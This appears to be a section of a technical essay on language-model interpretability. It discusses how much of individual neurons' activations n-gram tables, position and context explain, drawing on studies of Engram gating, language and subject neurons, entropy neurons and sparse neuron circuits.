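A plain n-gram table adds the same vector whenever the same words occur. Engram's gate lets the rest of the text change how much of that vector enters the residual stream, and removing the gate was among the changes that raised the loss most in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Engram also gave the lowest loss at layer 2, which is consistent with context being useful to the gate. Engram runs before attention in its block, so at layer 1 the stream contains only the current token's embedding, and layer 2 is the first layer where the gate can respond to text beyond the n-gram.

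Chen and colleagues measured how much the gate changes when the n-gram stays the same, using the sum of the squared gates over the model's four parallel residual streams. For "a good" in block 15, this sum was 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" and 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason". Because the gates are squared, this means the lookup contributed about one-seventh as much to the stream in the second phrase as in the first. For a typical table entry, the 90th percentile of the sum was 4.3 times the 10th percentile in block 15 and 2.0 times in block 2. Context therefore affects the later lookup more, as it seems to do with later neurons in ordinary models.

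A single gate can only scale the whole stored vector. Yang and colleagues point out that the useful part of the vector for "the bank" may differ between a text about money and one about a river. They built each vector from shared components and gave every component its own gate. In the 340-million-parameter model, perplexity on WikiText fell from 22.3 to 21.3 with this design, although other changes, including adding single-token entries, may account for some of the improvement. In the larger model, perplexity was the same as with no tables.

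*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia et al., 2026) lets context influence which entry the model retrieves. It converts the residual stream at each position into a set of discrete symbols and looks up short sequences of those symbols instead of tokens, so the same phrase can retrieve different entries in different contexts. In models with two billion parameters, this method scored an average of 0.62 percentage points higher than Engram across five benchmarks. It still used a contextual gate.

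Engram's gate is useful partly because it can suppress vectors that unrelated n-grams have altered by sharing a slot. Ordinary neurons don't have that problem, so the damage from removing the gate may overstate how much they need context. But STEM and TIDE give every token its own entry, and both still use the residual stream to control what the lookup contributes. MemoryLLM has no such control, and it predicted text less well than an ordinary model of the same total size until Flex-MemoryLLM restored some access to context.

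## What tokens, n-grams and position leave unexplained

The same full text always produces the same activation, so any variation that an accurate n-gram table doesn't predict comes from text before the n-gram. To find which part of that text matters, one can examine the positions where the table's prediction is furthest from the neuron's actual activation.

### Ranking and comparing residuals

The residual activation at a position is the activation minus the table's prediction:

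r = a − m(g)

Here m(g) can be the mean for a token or n-gram, or the sum of a token term and a position term. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build the table from one set of documents and calculate r at every position of another set. Within the first set, an n-gram that occurs only once always has a residual of zero, so it would never appear in the ranking.
2. Rank the positions by the absolute value of r.
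3. Near the top, look for texts that end in the same tokens as others but have very different residuals.
4. Run the model on only the last n tokens of each text, keeping the start marker, and increase n until the activation matches the run on the full text.

A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 4 on "bank" in financial text and 0 everywhere else. The sample contains 1,000 occurrences of "bank", 700 of them in financial text. The neuron's mean activation on "bank" is 2.8, and a token table explains about 70% of the variance. The residual is 1.2 on the financial uses and −2.8 on the others, so the 300 non-financial uses rank highest by absolute residual. A list of the neuron's strongest activations would include none of them.

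Bigrams help with phrases such as "river bank" and "investment bank". Suppose "the bank" accounts for 400 of the occurrences, 240 of them financial, and every other bigram settles the meaning. The bigram table then explains 86% of the variance, and all the remaining error is on "the bank". Two of those texts might end like this:

- "The loan was two months overdue, so on Monday Anna walked down to the bank"
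- "The river was two metres higher, so on Monday Anna walked down to the bank"

Each sentence ends a 500-token document on the same subject, and each word or comma is one token. Truncated runs might give these activations:

| Tokens kept | Earliest token kept | Loan text | River text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "bank" | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | the comma | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 11 | "overdue" or "higher" | 2.9 | 1.9 |
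| 14 | "was" | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 15 | "loan" or "river" | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| 500 | start of the document | 4.0 | 0.0 |

With ten tokens or fewer, the two inputs are identical, so the activations are too. With 15 tokens, both activations are close to their values in the full documents, and the largest jump comes when the inputs include "loan" and "river". Replacing "river" with "loan" in the full river document would show whether that word alone is responsible. If the activation stays near zero, the neuron probably depends on the subject of the whole document, and many other financial words could have caused the jump.

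The remainder can be large because the neuron depends on more context than the table holds, because the table groups texts by token while the neuron responds to a word, a grammatical role or a subject, or because several unrelated features share the neuron. These causes can overlap. For example, the "bank" neuron depends on more context than a trigram holds, but a table with one entry for each combination of token and subject would explain all of its variance.

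### How much context neurons need

Researchers have already used versions of the truncation step. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took the 20 prompts that most activated each neuron and removed text from the beginning of each prompt, as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation. The aim was to make the prompts easier to read, but the length of a shortened prompt also indicates how much context the neuron needs.

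*Neuron to Graph* (2023) removed earlier tokens step by step and averaged the results over 100 neurons in each layer. Neurons in later layers needed much longer contexts. The average activation fell smoothly as the context shrank, but a typical neuron's activation changed abruptly when important tokens were removed, such as those in the phrase "category: reptiles" for one neuron in layer 4. A smooth average can therefore hide neurons that each depend on a few specific words at different distances.

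*ADAG* (2026) provides the most relevant figures for a current gated model. It estimated how much each earlier token contributed to a neuron's activation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 128 random neurons per layer and the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly in either direction. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. The texts had at most 128 tokens, so the test could not detect dependence on tokens further back. It also provides little information about weaker activations.

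*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines the minimal context length of a model's prediction as the length of the shortest final stretch of a text from which the model predicts the next token correctly and confidently. One could define the same length for a neuron, using the shortest final stretch that reproduces its activation within some tolerance. Requiring all longer stretches to reproduce it too would be safer, because an activation computed from truncated text can match by chance. Measuring this length at random positions would show how much of the unexplained remainder a longer n-gram could capture.

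### First-layer neurons that respond to a whole passage

Even in the first layer, some neurons depend on a long stretch of text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of them in GPT-2 small, using the model's weights and a single sample text.

The method starts from the weight that an attention head gives to each token it can see. For the token at position i, this weight is approximately

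pᵢcᵢ / (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ)

where p depends on the token's position and c on which token it is. Normalisation mixes position and content, so the separation isn't exact, but it typically assigns only about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions.

Six of the first layer's heads spread their attention broadly and depend only weakly on which tokens they see. For these heads, the denominator averages over many tokens, so it stays fairly stable from one text to another. Gibson replaced it with values measured on one "calibration text" and used a single set of position weights for all six heads. If the current token and its position stay fixed, the heads' combined contribution to a neuron's pre-activation then becomes a weighted sum over the text:

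p₁s(x₁) + p₂s(x₂) + … + pₙs(xₙ)

Here s(x) is a score for token x, which can be calculated for the whole vocabulary without running the model on more text. For neuron 704, the highest-scoring tokens include "favour", "Labour" and "BBC", and the lowest-scoring include "favor", "color" and "Texas". The neuron responds to Commonwealth rather than American English. It had not activated on the calibration text, so a search for its strongest activations there would have missed it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious writing or computer code.

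To check the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 web texts, put "the" at the current position each time, and recorded the six heads' actual contribution. Across the context-sensitive neurons, the median correlation between this contribution and the approximation was 0.95, and the median fraction of variance unexplained was 0.14. A correlation of 0.95 would leave about 10% of the variance unexplained if the scale and average level were right, so the approximation seems to get these slightly wrong as well. For instance, it consistently underestimated the contribution in a passage from the Bible, where common words such as "the" occur at an unusual rate.

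The figure of 0.14 is the unexplained share of six heads' contribution when the current token is fixed, not of the neurons' full activations. In ordinary text the current token varies, and it may account for most of a neuron's variance. If the token contributed a variance of 4 to the pre-activation and the six heads contributed an unrelated variance of 1, the token would explain 80% of the total, and the weighted sum would explain about 17 of the remaining 20 percentage points.

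These neurons are early in the network but still depend on distant tokens. A British spelling can affect neuron 704 long after it has dropped out of the current bigram or trigram. However, the dependence on context is simple, because the sum needs only one score per token and one weight per position. A neuron can therefore have a short description even when every feasible n-gram table leaves much of its activation unexplained.

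So far this analysis works only for the first layer, and mainly for models that add a position vector to the residual stream. Rotary position encoding makes it harder because how much more an attention head attends to one token than another can change with the tokens' positions.

### Neurons for a language or subject

Pythia models have neurons that respond to the language of a text. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues found them by averaging each neuron's activation over whole texts and training classifiers to identify the language. They then recorded the activation on every token to check that a supposed French neuron didn't respond only to a narrower feature, such as French nouns.

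Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with about 524,000, the increase was only 0.2%. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed.

They also found a real neuron like the invented "bank" neuron. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B responds to it only in Go code. If 5% of the "return" tokens in a sample came from Go, a neuron that fired equally strongly on all of those and on nothing else would have a token share of about 5%. Adding a label for the programming language would raise the share to 100%.

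Labels for whole texts have exceptions too. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons stay off in comments. Ranking the residuals after subtracting each language's mean would put these exceptions at the top.

The language of a text can affect how a model handles short n-grams. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) studied a neuron in a Pythia model that responds to German. Fixing the neuron's activation at its mean raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. Early in training, the model could predict certain German trigrams without this neuron, but by the end of training those predictions depended heavily on it. A trigram table would therefore leave out part of how the trained model processes these trigrams.

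Most of the 229 German neurons in that study had no noticeable effect on the loss, so a large unexplained share of one such neuron's activation may matter very little.

### Choosing a better description of the input

Longer n-grams are a poor way to explain a neuron that responds to a grammatical role. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 8 of Pythia 6.9B that activates on all passive verbs in their data. It also activates on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that modify a noun, as in "the house built last year". A neuron in the next layer activates on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs.

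The token "built" can be active or passive, but a token table would give both uses the same value. A trigram table would separate "was built by" from "they built a", but it would need an entry for each verb and each combination of nearby words. A table with one entry for each grammatical role could capture the same distinction with far fewer entries. Software that labels grammar usually reads the whole sentence, but the role labels should depend only on the words up to the current one, because the neuron cannot respond to later words.

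It is also easy to misidentify the subject a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues calculated neurons' average activation on every token in the vocabulary and found that most of those that had seemed to respond to the names of athletes in a particular sport responded to words about that sport in general. The one that had appeared to be for hockey seemed to respond to Canada instead.

A label can also score well in a test while describing only part of what a neuron does. One neuron distinguished the titles of scientific papers from other text almost perfectly, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to affect the score. Those headings would have stood out in a ranking of residuals, because the table would predict almost no activation on them.

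### Several features in one neuron

A large enough bigram table can cover thousands of unrelated bigrams, so superposition alone does not leave activation unexplained. It becomes a problem when some of the neuron's features depend on longer context, or when a researcher expects one short description to cover them all. The largest residuals may then fall into unrelated groups, such as legal texts and lists of chemicals, and each group needs its own comparison of matching texts.

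Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate such features using only the model's weights. Multiplying one of a neuron's weight vectors by the output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the vector represents a single concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores while most others stay near zero. They measure this pattern with kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has unusually extreme values.

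Their method, ROTATE, searches for a vector close to the original but with higher kurtosis. It then excludes that vector's most extreme tokens and searches again, 50 times in all. The team calls the resulting vectors vocabulary channels and uses a language model to describe each one.

They tested the method on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, a language model wrote 40 texts that fitted a channel's description and 40 that didn't, and the channel passed if the first set activated the neuron significantly more. In another, a language model saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five options. For comparison, the team also described the neurons using features from sparse autoencoders. The ranges below cover the four layers:

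| Test | Random channels | Autoencoder features | ROTATE channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts fitting the description activate the neuron more | 17–25% | 33–49% | 46–71% |
| Model picks the matching description | 20% | 36–49% | 49–60% |

Removing a channel from the gate's weights reduced the neuron's activation to nearly zero on the texts that best matched the channel and left it almost unchanged on other texts. This is good evidence that different parts of a neuron's weights cause it to respond to different inputs.

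Random guessing would get 20% right on the second test, so its percentages overstate how often the model recognised the right description. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the description, it recognised about 36% to 50% of the matches. The texts came from the 1,000 strongest activations in a sample of 2 million tokens, so they represent at most 0.05% of positions.

Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channels into a single description of each neuron and compared it with descriptions based on the texts that activate the neuron most. In Llama, on texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, the combined descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons with the strongest of these methods. These activations are lower than those researchers usually examine, but still near the top of the neuron's range. None of the tests measured how much variance the descriptions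 explain in ordinary text.

### Late neurons with a recognisable output

Late-layer neurons are often easier to describe by their effect on the next-token scores than by the inputs that activate them. In their study of universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues describe late prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a few related tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower them. They also found partition neurons, which divide the vocabulary in two. For example, one raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of all others.

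If a neuron responds to the chance that a year comes next, the model's probability for a year may predict the neuron's activation better than any n-gram table. One could test this by measuring how much of the residual variance that probability explains. Because the neuron affects the model's final prediction, the probability should be computed from the residual stream just before the neuron's layer.

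This approach works less well for early neurons. In *ADAG*, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the score of the correct next token was at an earlier position more than half the time. In those cases, the neuron's output must have reached the prediction through attention, so comparing its output vector directly with token scores could be misleading.

Some neurons affect the prediction without favouring particular tokens. A neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium makes a head in the next layer attend more to the start marker, which reduces the head's output. Entropy neurons, in the final layer, change how confident the model is. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

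Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how entropy neurons work. These neurons have long output vectors that point in directions with almost no direct effect on token scores. But the vectors enlarge the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales down everything in it. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second. If an entropy neuron then doubles the size of the stream, the scores fall to 2 and 1, and the first token is still the top prediction but only about 2.7 times as likely as the second.

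One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small responds to repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token sequences and repeated each one immediately. The model became much more confident during the second copy, and the neuron became more active. When they limited the neuron's activation to its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too confident.

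The same trigrams occur in both copies, so a trigram table would predict the same activation each time. Position doesn't seem to cause the difference in activation, although a table of positions could distinguish the copies in this experiment. The neuron depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. When the researchers made three of these heads attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation in the second copy fell almost to its level in the first.

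### Groups of neurons behind a behaviour

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the neurons responsible for particular behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", the verb should be singular, although the last three words suggest a plural. A neuron that helps with this choice must depend on more than a trigram.

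Researchers scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between singular and plural versions of a sentence by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the choice of verb. When they let only the 200 or so highest-scoring neurons vary and fixed the rest at their mean activations, the model preferred the correct verb form almost as strongly as before. Fixing only those high-scoring neurons removed nearly all of the preference.

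The researchers also studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An automatic search found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the answer. From these, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state.

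The 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. The other 234 may be harder to describe or have less obvious roles. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

One neuron in layer 23 had a consistent effect across 50 questions of this kind. Changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. The neuron's automatically generated description is the word "is" in text about state capitals. If that description is right, a token table would predict the neuron's activation poorly, because the table's single entry for "is" averages over every use of the word.
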